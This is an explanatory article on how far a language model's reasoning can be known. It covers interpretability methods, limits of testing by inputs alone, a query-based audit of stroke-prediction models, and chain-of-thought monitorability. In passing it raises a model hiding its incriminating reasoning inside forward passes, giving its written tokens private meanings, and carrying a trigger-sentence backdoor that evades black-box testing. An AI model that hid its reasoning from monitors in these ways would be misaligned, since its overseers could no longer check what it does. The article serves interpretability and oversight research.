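# How much of an AI system's reasoning can be known when its architecture resists inspection

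## What does it mean to know a system's reasoning, and what gets in the way?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks, which are very long calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers don't set these numbers by hand but write a training procedure that adjusts them over a vast quantity of text. The finished network can translate, write programs or solve equations by methods that its developers did not choose and mostly cannot describe. Developers "specify how models learn, but not what they learn", according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues of attempts to find out what models have learned.

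Interpretability is the study of a model's reasoning, meaning the intermediate steps that lead from an input to an output. Some of those steps may appear as text, but others exist only as numbers inside the network, which look nothing like an argument to a person reading them.

### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all of these models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the vector that arrived, so that, leaving aside some rescaling:

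vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + perceptron output

The vector at each position is therefore a running total to which every layer contributes. The weights are the numbers that determine what a layer computes. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every input. The vectors are activations, which are temporary and differ between inputs.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a fixed table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks a token according to the scores. The computation from input to scores is called a forward pass, and each pass yields one token. To get the next token, the software appends the chosen one to the input and runs another pass.

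Many current models use that loop by writing out their reasoning, also called chain of thought, before they give an answer. Because each token of this reasoning returns as input, a later pass can build on a result that an earlier pass wrote down, which makes the text part of the calculation.

But a single pass can also contain several steps. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, an online guide to one method of reading activations, asks Qwen, a model whose weights are public, how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Qwen answers correctly without any written working. The obvious way to reach "8" is to identify the animal as a spider first, but the word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. If Qwen did this, that step of its reasoning was unwritten.

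### Outputs, states and procedures

A person who asks how the model handled the spider question may want to know any of three things. The simplest is what the model will output for this question and others like it. They may also want to know what information the model holds partway through, such as whether any activations in the middle layers represent a spider. Or they may want to know the procedure by which the model gets from webs to a spider, and from a spider to the number 8.

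*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) names the two kinds of inside knowledge. Variable transparency means people can understand snapshots of a model's intermediate states. Algorithmic transparency means they can use those snapshots to reconstruct the process that led to the output. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, used "algorithmic transparency" differently, to mean an understanding of the algorithm that trains the model.

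Someone can predict a system's outputs well without knowing the procedure that produces them. Two models might both answer "8" when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. One identifies the spider and then retrieves its number of legs, while the other has only learned to associate web-spinning with the number. They could agree on many similar questions and then differ on one about the animal's eyes. Barez and colleagues warn that models with identical behaviour may run radically different computations, one robust and another dependent on brittle shortcuts.

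*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) builds the distinction into a standard for explanations. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate states closely match the model's activations at each layer, over some range of inputs. By this standard, an explanation can match all of the model's outputs and still be wrong about how the model computes them.

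### Three kinds of resistance

Sometimes the only obstacle is that the owner keeps the model private. Customers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, can send it text and read its replies. Researchers call this black-box access, in contrast to white-box access, which lets them examine the model's weights and activations. Studying a model's internal mechanisms requires reading and changing its activations, and Barez and colleagues note that black-box deployments often allow neither.

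Withheld access also limits how far outsiders can check a published result. Anthropic's researchers traced a version of the spider question through the company's Claude models. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, reports a reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. The reproduction is good evidence that the findings are not peculiar to Claude, but it is not an independent inspection of Claude.

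A model's reasoning is also harder to know when the model carries its steps forward as vectors. An ordinary transformer has to produce a token at the end of every pass, so a long calculation leaves a written record. Some newer designs relax that requirement. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, for instance, passes dense vectors as well as tokens from one step to the next, and nobody can read those vectors without further work. Because such a model may have the same layers as an ordinary transformer, Engels and colleagues use the word "architecture" for the whole computation that runs when the model is in use, including any repeated steps and whatever passes between them.

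Finally, a model can be fully open to inspection and still be hard to understand. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* describes a puzzle in which the trading firm published a complete network, "weights and all", and invited readers to work out what it did. The network output 0 for almost every input, so trying random inputs revealed little, and the puzzle's makers were not sure that anyone could solve it. They did know that the network had an intended purpose to discover, because they had designed it by hand, but there is no such assurance with a trained network.

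For Ayonrinde and Jaburi, this predicament reverses the usual order of science. Physicists and biologists work with imprecise instruments and look for mathematics that fits what they observe, whereas interpretability researchers start with the mathematics. They can record every activation exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any number, yet they still do not understand the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi locate this gap using David Marr's three levels of analysis, a 1982 scheme for understanding machines that process information. Marr asked what a machine computes and why, what algorithm and representations it uses, and how physical parts carry the algorithm out. People know essentially everything about the physical level of neural networks, which consists of matrix multiplications on computer chips, but they do not know the algorithm or its purpose.

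A network's reasoning is hard to know partly because the components that are easiest to inspect seldom have just one meaning. Barez and colleagues describe how a single neuron, one of the numbers inside a layer, often responds strongly to several unrelated concepts. Some of the concepts a network uses may also have no human name.

A single system can have several of these obstacles, and removing one leaves the others in place. If a company released the weights of a model that reasons in vectors, outsiders could inspect the vectors but would still need a way to interpret them.

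### Reading a state and changing it

The simplest way to read an activation is to apply the model's own last step to it. In vocabulary projection, usually called the logit lens, researchers multiply a vector from an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers, and look at which tokens score highest. The method works fairly well in late layers, but in early layers the results are often gibberish because the vectors are not yet in the format the output step uses.

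Gurnee and colleagues (2026) corrected for this mismatch in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic study that the review discusses. For each layer, they measured how a small change to the vector there alters the final-layer vectors at the same position and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand sample texts. The average is a matrix *J*, the Jacobian. The ordinary projection computes scores from *W* × *h*, where *W* is the unembedding matrix and *h* is the activation. Their Jacobian lens computes them from *W* × *J* × *h*, again leaving aside some rescaling. The logit lens is the special case in which *J* leaves *h* unchanged.

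With this lens, the word "spider" showed up in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model processed the question about webs. The intermediate steps were even clearer in arithmetic. On the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completes with 49, 21 reached the top of the readings first, followed by 42 in higher layers and 49 only near the end. However, the lens can show only what a single token can express, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

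A probe is more flexible because it can test for any property that a researcher has labelled examples of. To build a spider probe, a researcher would collect activations from many prompts that imply a spider and many that imply other animals, then train a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the classifier succeeds on new prompts, the activations contain information that distinguishes spiders from other animals.

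Even that modest conclusion can be wrong, because a powerful classifier can find patterns in noise or pick up something that merely accompanies spiders in the examples. Barez and colleagues recommend a check that Hewitt and Liang devised in 2019, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real one. If the difference is small, the probe's success is weak evidence about the model. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the model may contain the information in a form too complicated for the probe to extract.

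Unlike projection and probing, an intervention changes an internal state and then lets the rest of the pass run. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of an activation lay along the two directions in vector space that their lens associates with "spider" and "ant", then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the swapped-in concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

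The "spider" direction might already contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would insert the new answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the answers themselves and comparing the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the hidden step took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%, as expected if the model works out the animal before the number. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* finds the argument convincing overall, but adds that the two swaps were about equally effective on some of the Qwen prompts. The case for a separate intermediate step is therefore strong across the set of questions but weaker for some individual ones.

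### Present or used

A probe can show that a value is present in a model's activations, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it. Gurnee and colleagues found that presence and use can differ in practice. They gave Claude passages in Spanish and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The word "Spanish" was about equally readable in the activations in all four tasks.

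The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model now named the language as French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The pattern held across eight passages. Someone who had only read the activations could not have told which tasks relied on the readable "Spanish".

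It would be a mistake to conclude that the model continued the passage without using any information about its language. It must have drawn on that information in some other form, one which the swap did not touch. Barez and colleagues make the general point in connection with amnesic probing, a technique that deletes whatever a probe has found. If *h* is the activation and *w* the direction that the probe relies on, the researcher replaces *h* with

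*h* − (*h* · *w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

which removes the part of *h* that lies along *w*, and then watches for a change in the model's performance. A large drop suggests that the deleted information mattered. No drop proves very little, because a second copy or an alternative pathway may have kept the behaviour going. A drop can mislead as well if the deletion damaged neighbouring information, so a careful experimenter also removes random components of the same size for comparison.

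Information can also matter a great deal even when it is hard to read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines a transformer that counts objects in images. In the middle layers, the vectors at the objects' positions influenced the answer, though probes could extract the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, probes could read the count accurately from the vectors at those positions, but replacing the vectors had little effect on the answer. A search guided by probe accuracy alone would have wrongly picked the final layers.

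*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result about the features a probe relies on. The researchers split a model's activations into many separate features and deleted some of them. The model's output flipped far more often when they deleted features that both the probe and the model used than when they deleted equally large sets of random features or features that only the probe used. Many of the features that made the probe accurate therefore had little effect on the model's output.

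Even a successful intervention doesn't reveal the procedure a model follows. The ant experiment shows that something in the middle of the forward pass represents the animal and that the answer depends on it, but not how the layers turn "spins webs" into a spider, or a spider into "8". For this reason, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes the Jacobian lens as a tool for finding variables that will probably reveal little about how the model computes them.

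### From outputs to internals

Evidence about a model's reasoning can be roughly ordered by the access it requires. Outputs come first, since anyone who can send inputs can collect them. They are direct evidence of what the model will do, but only indirect evidence of how it does it. Written reasoning comes next, where the provider shows it. Anthropic asked in 2025 whether Claude's step-by-step explanations, which look like a record of its reasoning, represent the steps that led to an answer or sometimes give a plausible argument for a conclusion already reached. Weights and activations come last. Studying them requires white-box access and a lot of work, but it lets a researcher change a suspected step inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

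## What can inputs and outputs alone reveal?

In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore studied what a person can learn about a system by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, without opening it. He worked with finite automata, among the simplest mathematical models of a computer. An automaton has a fixed number of internal states. Each input symbol moves it from one state to another, and each state produces an output. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) describes a Moore experiment, in which the experimenter feeds in a series of symbols, watches the outputs and tries to work out which state the machine started in.

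If two states of a machine lead to the same outputs whatever symbols follow, no experiment from outside can tell them apart. Merging all such states gives the smallest machine with the same behaviour, and Calude and colleagues prove that there is only one, apart from the labels on its states. The outputs therefore determine this smallest machine, but the machine being tested may have more states and go through them differently. Calude and colleagues give an example of two ten-state machines that have the same behaviour, although no translation of one machine's states into the other's preserves the moves between states.

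### Three machines that check parity

Suppose two machines are meant to output whether a string of bits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Machine A has a single bit of memory, which starts at 0 and flips whenever a 1 arrives. It outputs "odd" if the bit is 1 and "even" if it is 0. Machine B counts the 1s and outputs whether the count is odd or even, but its counter stops at nine. The machines agree on all 1,022 non-empty strings of up to nine bits. On a string of ten 1s, A outputs "even" while B, still at nine, outputs "odd".

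An examiner could run a thousand different tests and miss this. The choice of tests matters more than their number, because only one of the 1,024 ten-bit strings distinguishes B from A, but about a third of all twenty-bit strings do. An examiner who knew how many states the machines had could be certain of finding any difference by testing every string up to a fixed length, since two automata with *m* and *n* states that differ at all differ on some string of at most *m* + *n* − 2 symbols. Machine A has two states and Machine B has ten, so the limit is ten symbols, the length of the string that separates them. Without a limit on size, no number of successful tests is enough, because a machine might count correctly up to the longest string tested and fail on the next one. The limit doesn't help with a large language model either, because the model has so many possible internal states that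 nobody could test all the strings.

Machine C counts the 1s without ever stopping. It gives the same answer as A on every string but works differently. After the string 10101, C's memory holds the number 3 and A's holds a single 1.

Machine B shows that a system can match a description on every test so far and still depart from it on the next. More and better tests reduce that risk, but they don't help with Machine C, because its answers don't show whether it counts or flips a bit. Finding that out requires evidence beyond inputs and outputs.

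### Learning a machine by asking questions

In 1987 Dana Angluin showed that an experimenter can learn a finite automaton exactly by asking a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, the experimenter picks a string and asks whether the machine accepts it. In an equivalence query, the experimenter proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a string that the proposed automaton misclassifies. Worrell (2017) describes the method, with some later refinements, in *Exactly Learning Regular Languages with Membership and Equivalence Queries*.

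The learner keeps a list of strings that lead to different states of the hidden machine, and a list of endings that show those states are different. Suppose the hidden machine is B, and "odd" counts as accepting. The learner begins by asking about the empty string, 0, 1, 10 and 11. The answers fit a machine with two states, one for even and one for odd, so the learner first proposes Machine A. It can discover the mistake only if the teacher returns a counterexample, such as ten 1s.

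The learner then looks for the point in that string where its proposal went wrong. It cuts the string near the middle, replaces the first part with the state that the proposal assigned to it, and checks with a membership query whether the hidden machine's answer changes. If it does, the mistake lies in the first part, and if not, there is one in the second. The learner keeps halving the stretch in this way until a single symbol is left, which takes about log *n* queries for a string of *n* symbols. At that symbol, the proposal has treated two different states as one. The learner adds the missing state, and the ending that exposed it, to its lists and makes a new proposal. For a machine with *m* states and an alphabet of *k* symbols, where the longest counterexample has *n* symbols, the method needs at most *m* equivalence queries and

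(*m* + *mk*) *m* + *m* log *n*

membership queries. Machine B would take at most ten proposals and fewer than 350 membership queries, provided the teacher always returned the shortest counterexample.

Even this method recovers only the smallest machine with the right behaviour. If the sealed box contained Machine C, the learner would produce Machine A, and the teacher would accept it as correct.

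An equivalence query is also much harder to get answered than a membership query. Anyone with an account can see what a language model does with a particular input, but nobody can certify that a description of the model is right for every input. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1987) compares equivalence queries with random sampling, the usual substitute. A learner who tests each proposal on enough random inputs can conclude that it is probably right about most inputs of the kind sampled. By that standard, an examiner who sampled only short strings would accept Machine A as a description of Machine B.

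### Block's conversation machine

Whether a hidden difference in procedure matters depends on what we want to know. The philosopher Ned Block thought it could determine whether a system was intelligent at all. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by choosing the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. The machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further remark, it narrows the search to conversations that match everything said so far.

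Such a machine would reply sensibly to anything, and not by luck, since it has a stored reply for whatever the person might type. Block still thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the internal process that produces it. He allows that Martians whose minds work quite differently from ours could be fully intelligent, and claims only that some processes, such as looking up stored replies, rule intelligence out.

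Block answers the objection that nobody could build the machine by saying that it only needs to be logically possible, since his argument targets a definition of intelligence. The objection rests on the number of possible conversations. Block takes up an old estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred sentences, so there would be 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. If the definition's defenders add that an intelligent system must avoid this combinatorial explosion, they place a condition on its internal process and so concede that behavior alone doesn't define intelligence.

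The objection is more useful to someone studying a real system than it was to Block's opponents. A language model with a trillion weights cannot contain 10^1500 stored conversations, so its good replies and a rough idea of its size are enough to show that it doesn't look up every reply. It could still look up some of them. Block also describes a machine that combines a fairly small number of stored conversations with a bag of tricks for everything else, and that might do as well as most people in a long test. To detect such a mixture, an examiner has to find inputs that the stored material doesn't cover.

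### What errors reveal about a procedure

Machines A and C could still differ in response time, which an outsider can measure. If C keeps its count in binary, it has to rewrite eleven digits to get from 1,023 to 1,024, while A flips one bit as usual. If each digit takes time to write, an outsider can tell the machines apart by timing them, even though their answers always match. Response time is less informative about a language model. An ordinary transformer sends every token through the same layers, so a hard step need not take longer than an easy one, and the delay a customer measures also depends on how busy the provider's computers are.

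Errors are often better evidence, because different procedures tend to fail in different cases. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used errors to study GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models. Because the models were trained to predict the next word of internet text, the researchers predicted that they would do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even where likelihood should make no difference.

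One of the eleven tasks was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A program that decodes such messages works equally well on any message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely series of words. It also mattered how far the letters were shifted. A shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something that had not been exactly planned from the beginning when the shift was 13, but when the same sentence was shifted by 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

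The other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence, but only 53% when it was not. It could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When McCoy and colleagues asked it to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

These scores are long out of date, but the same kind of inference still works. The pattern is strong evidence that GPT-4 was not relying only on a general decoding procedure, which should not fail more often on unlikely messages. It is much weaker evidence about what GPT-4 did instead. The model may have memorised which letter stands for which under the common shift. It may also have decoded the letters roughly and then chosen a likely sentence that more or less fitted. The apocalypse sentence suggests something like the latter,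 because its first four words have the same lengths as those of the correct answer, but that is a single example.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) treats the cipher result as an example of analysis at the highest of Marr's three levels, which concerns what a system computes and why. On this view, the result explains a tendency in the model's behaviour by the problem the model was trained to solve, but other methods are needed to find the algorithm it uses.

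Errors can also be used to compare two systems. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested whether the same everyday reasoning questions were difficult for people and for 42 language models with public weights. For each question, the study measured the gap between the scores that a model gave to competing answers. When that gap was one standard deviation larger, people's accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher. The figure hardly changed after the study allowed for how common the wording was, so familiar phrases don't seem to explain the link. A shared procedure could explain it, as the paper's subtitle suggests, but the same questions might also be hard for people and models even if they reason differently.

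All of this depends on trying inputs for which the candidate procedures would give different answers. McCoy and colleagues could choose such inputs because they had a theory of where the models would fail. Without such a theory, an examiner may learn as little as random inputs revealed about Jane Street's puzzle network.

Queries can sometimes also reveal a model's internal dimensions and some of its weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) found the length of the internal vectors of commercial OpenAI models. For two older models, they also recovered the unembedding matrix, up to a change of coordinates. This matrix multiplies a vector produced by the earlier layers, and recovering it does not show how those layers produce that vector.

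### A blinded audit by queries alone

It is easiest to measure how much an examiner can learn from queries in practice when someone else has planted faults in the system. Liu and Yang (2026) ran such a test in November 2026 and described it in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They used the language model GPT-6 Astra to examine much simpler models that predict what will happen to a patient after a stroke.

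Liu and Yang trained the prediction models on the International Stroke Trial, a public database of 19,435 patients in 36 countries. Each model takes 25 facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness, and estimates either the risk of death within six months or the risk of death or dependency at six months. For each outcome, they trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds of model built from decision trees, for eight models in all. They then made three flawed copies of each model.

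The models give risk as log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. On this scale, subtracting 1 turns a risk of 50% into one of about 27%. If *f*(*x*) is the original prediction for patient *x*, the flawed copy returns *f*(*x*) + *δ*(*x*), where *δ* is the planted flaw:

| Flaw | What *δ*(*x*) does | Runs in which GPT-6 Astra found it | Models in which a script found it |
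|---|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | Subtracts 1 for patients who meet two or three conditions, such as women who have lost half their field of vision | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversed risk factor | Adds −2(*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*ref)), where *x*ref is the same patient with the risk factor at a reference value | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Implausible step | Adds or subtracts 1 above an arbitrary cut-off, such as age 69 | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |

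The formula for a reversed factor makes a patient's risk fall by as much as the factor should have raised it.

GPT-6 Astra examined each of the 32 models three times. It could write code that sent invented patients to the model and received predictions, but it had no access to the model's internals or to any files. Its instructions were to write a formula that reproduced the predictions and to list any misjudged subgroups, effects in the wrong direction and abrupt steps, with no mention that anyone had planted flaws. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before they trained any model, and a program applied them. They recorded all 1,219 tool calls in these runs and found no attempt to look inside a model.

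GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. All three misses were on one model, in which Liu and Yang had made the smallest of their reversals, to the effect of a visuospatial disorder. Because the three runs on each model always agreed, they count as 24 separate cases rather than 72, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. GPT-6 Astra listed the flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

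GPT-6 Astra listed 1,132 problems, and a program could check 1,089 of them against the models. Of these, 60% failed, where Liu and Yang had expected at most 10%. Most of the failures described something real but small. In 412 cases the effect existed in the reported direction but fell below the threshold of 0.25 log-odds. Nearly all of these were small steps in the predictions of the tree-based models, which change in steps by design. Another 79 reports held for at least 5% of patients. The remaining 164, or 15% of those checked, described effects that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. They sorted the failures this way after seeing the results, so the breakdown is less reliable than the 60% figure.

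The lists were even longer for models without a planted flaw, averaging 17 problems against 10 for the flawed copies. Of the 24 runs on clean models, 21 reported at least one problem, and the top problem passed the check in only six. A hospital that did not know whether its model had a serious flaw therefore could not assume that the first problem listed was one. It would have to test each reported problem with further queries, which a program can run without patient data.

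The set-up also contributed to the detection rate. The flaws were large, and the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. A script that Liu and Yang wrote to find the flaws found all 24, and none of its reports failed the check. This is not surprising, because they knew the kinds of flaw when they wrote it, gave it a list of established risk factors and had it measure problems much as the check did. But the comparison suggests that large flaws of a known kind are not very difficult to find in these models. No one has tested how well GPT-6 Astra would find a kind of flaw it had not been told to look for.

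GPT-6 Astra's formulas accurately described the models' outputs. On patients outside the training data, they matched the models' predictions with an average *R*² of 0.976, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.959 for a formula that an analyst might fit. They were also longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42. The formulas describe the models in the same way that Machine A describes Machine C. They are sums of simple terms, but the models are neural networks and collections of decision trees, neither of which calculates its predictions that way.

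An accurate description of a model may still be wrong about patients. From the clean models, GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships that doctors would not expect. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of factors. Much of what it correctly described was noise the models had learned in training.

### Whether the weights added anything

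Liu and Yang also let GPT-6 Astra examine the two clean neural networks with their weights loaded into the tool. Its formulas were about as accurate as those it produced from queries alone (*R*² of 0.951 against 0.947). Since neither network had a planted flaw, this part of the test could not measure whether weights help to find one.

Liu and Yang's earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (2026), offers a better comparison. They trained small networks, with at most 38,401 weights, on simulated patients and planted a relationship in some of them, such as a risk that rises only when two laboratory values are both high. With a tool for running calculations, GPT-6 Astra recovered the relationship in all 27 runs with the weights and all 12 with only predictions. Another network was trained on records that left out some deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra identified the affected group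 in all three runs with the weights and all three without them. On a matching network without that fault, it raised one false alarm in three runs with the weights and none without them.

The ability to calculate made far more difference. When Liu and Yang put the weights in the prompt and took the tool away, GPT-6 Astra still read networks of 353 weights reliably. At 3,457 weights, it found the relationship between two laboratory values in only one run out of three. The weights fully determined the predictions, but the model could not reliably work out their combined effect without the tool.

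Queries did so well here partly because the networks were easy to explore from outside. They take between 11 and 25 numbers, many of which can only be 0 or 1, and their predictions mostly change smoothly. An examiner can vary one number at a time, then two together, and soon cover most of what the network does. A language model takes text, and Block used an estimate of 10^30 for the number of grammatical twenty-word sentences alone. If a developer has trained a model to misbehave only when given one particular sentence, an examiner who can only query it has to find that sentence or something close to it. The clinical results give little idea of how often that would succeed.

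## How much of its reasoning must a model write down?

An examiner can't test a language model on every input, but may be able to read the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. How much that text reveals depends partly on whether the model needed to write it. If the model couldn't have reached the answer without the text, at least some of the steps that mattered must have passed through it; otherwise, those steps may be missing.

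*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) distinguishes necessity, where a model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning, from propensity, where it writes out its reasoning only because training has given it the habit. Further training can remove the habit, but a model that needs to write out its reasoning will still need to for as long as it has the same architecture.

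### Why long calculations pass through text

The necessity comes from the direction information moves through a transformer. Each layer takes its input from the layer below, at the current position in the text and at earlier ones. A result that first appears in layer 20 can directly influence only layers 21 and above, at the same position or later ones. It can reach layer 1 only through the token that the model produces at the end of the pass and reads in the next one.

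A model with 26 layers can run only as many dependent steps as those layers allow before it produces a token. A longer input gives each layer more to do in parallel, but it doesn't add layers. To run more dependent steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result, as a person does with long multiplication.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that transformers must use written reasoning as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand this reasoning by default. Only the first claim follows from the architecture, because a model could give its tokens private meanings and still use them as working memory. They expect models to keep the ordinary meanings because models first learn language by predicting human text, but this could fail to hold for future models. They also warn that a model might write down only harmless reasoning and do the incriminating part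 inside its forward passes.

### Tasks without a shortcut

Some tasks that seem to need many dependent steps can be done in fewer. Machine A, the parity machine with one bit of memory, finds the parity of a string by reading one symbol at a time. A transformer can take a shortcut by counting all the 1s at once and checking whether the total is odd, because attention gathers information from many positions within a single layer.

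*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studies a task that has no such shortcut. There are 60 ways to turn a twenty-sided die so that it fills the same space as before. The model is given a list of these turns and has to name the single turn that has the same effect as the whole list. The order of the turns matters, so counting them is not enough.

He and colleagues treat a forward pass as a Boolean circuit, a diagram of simple operations joined by wires. Boolean circuits come from complexity theory and are unrelated to the circuits that interpretability researchers look for inside models. For any given transformer, the depth of the Boolean circuit stays the same however long the input is. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, Boolean circuits of fixed depth can only guess at the combined turn once the list is long enough, so the same is true of any transformer that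 answers without written reasoning. Filler tokens such as rows of dots don't help, because they let the model do more work in parallel but don't add depth.

In tests on small transformers by He and colleagues, models that wrote down the combined turn after each item on the list were right every time, on lists of up to 128 turns. When the researchers replaced the writing with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about what guessing would give (1.7%). Models that had learned to answer without writing could follow about 8 turns with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

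Models of every size had a limit on the number of turns. Doubling the layers almost quadrupled that number, so the limit was not one turn per layer. One likely reason is that a model can combine neighbouring turns in pairs, then combine the pairs, so seven rounds would be enough for 128 turns. The theorem applies to sufficiently long lists, but it doesn't give the length at which a particular model has to start writing.

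*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer gains little computational power from writing intermediate tokens if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the input's length, the transformer can do anything a finite automaton can, which it cannot do in a single pass if standard conjectures hold.

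Other researchers have looked for the smallest number of tokens that a task requires. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, assume a limit on how much information a transformer can move at once. Wherever the text is cut, the later part can receive only a fixed-size summary of the earlier part and a fixed number of its individual tokens. Under this limit, the number of reasoning tokens a model needs to decide whether a string contains more 1s than 0s grows at least in proportion to the string's length. The proof constructs two strings with opposite answers that give a model the same information at every step if its chain is too short, so it gets one of them wrong. In experiments, the length of GPT-5.2's reasoning on this task and two others grew roughly in line with the length of the input. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention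 Transformers* proves similar limits for a simplified kind of transformer whose attention picks out particular positions instead of averaging over many.

However, the Boolean circuits that He and colleagues use can decide whether the 1s outnumber the 0s with a single gate. Whether a model has to write anything down for this task therefore depends on which idealisation describes the model better. The Boolean circuits can do everything a forward pass can, so no forward pass can do a task that is beyond them. The information limit of Tomlinson and colleagues is a hypothesis about where real models fail. It gives stronger bounds, but they are only as reliable as the hypothesis.

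### Measuring the longest unwritten calculation

These results describe how the need for writing grows with the task, but don't give a figure for any particular model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes one. A model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent operations it can run between two states that people can read. A layer is not a fixed amount of work, and a designer could always relabel two layers as one, so the measure counts operations even though counting layers would be simpler.

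Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead imagine rewriting the network as a Boolean circuit. In their version, each wire carries a number of fixed precision. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to a single number. The depth of the Boolean circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Since many Boolean circuits can compute the same function, they define the depth of a network by the shallowest one:

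Depth(*f*) = the minimum, over permitted Boolean circuits *C* that compute *f*, of the longest path in *C*

The definition permits Boolean circuits whose size is at most polynomial in the number of weights, which means roughly that a circuit may grow as a fixed power of that number but not exponentially. This limit rules out giant lookup tables. Without it, a circuit could store the right output for every possible input, much as Block's machine stores conversations, and a model that reasoned at length in vectors might then count as shallow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that other artificial shortcuts may fit within the limit, and suggest that experts could restrict the definition to circuits they consider reasonable.

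A model runs many forward passes as it writes, so the next step is to join them into one large Boolean circuit and mark the nodes that people can read. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth found by tracing the wires back from each readable node until they reach other readable nodes. If every token is readable, an ordinary transformer's opaque serial depth is that of a single forward pass, however much it writes.

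Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and changes a negative result to zero. All four neurons work at once, so the depth is 1 + 1 = 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights, adds the products and changes a negative result to zero. A gate can add only two numbers, so the addition takes two rounds, first within pairs and then between the two sums. The depth is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
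- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds the products, for a depth of 1 + 2 = 3.

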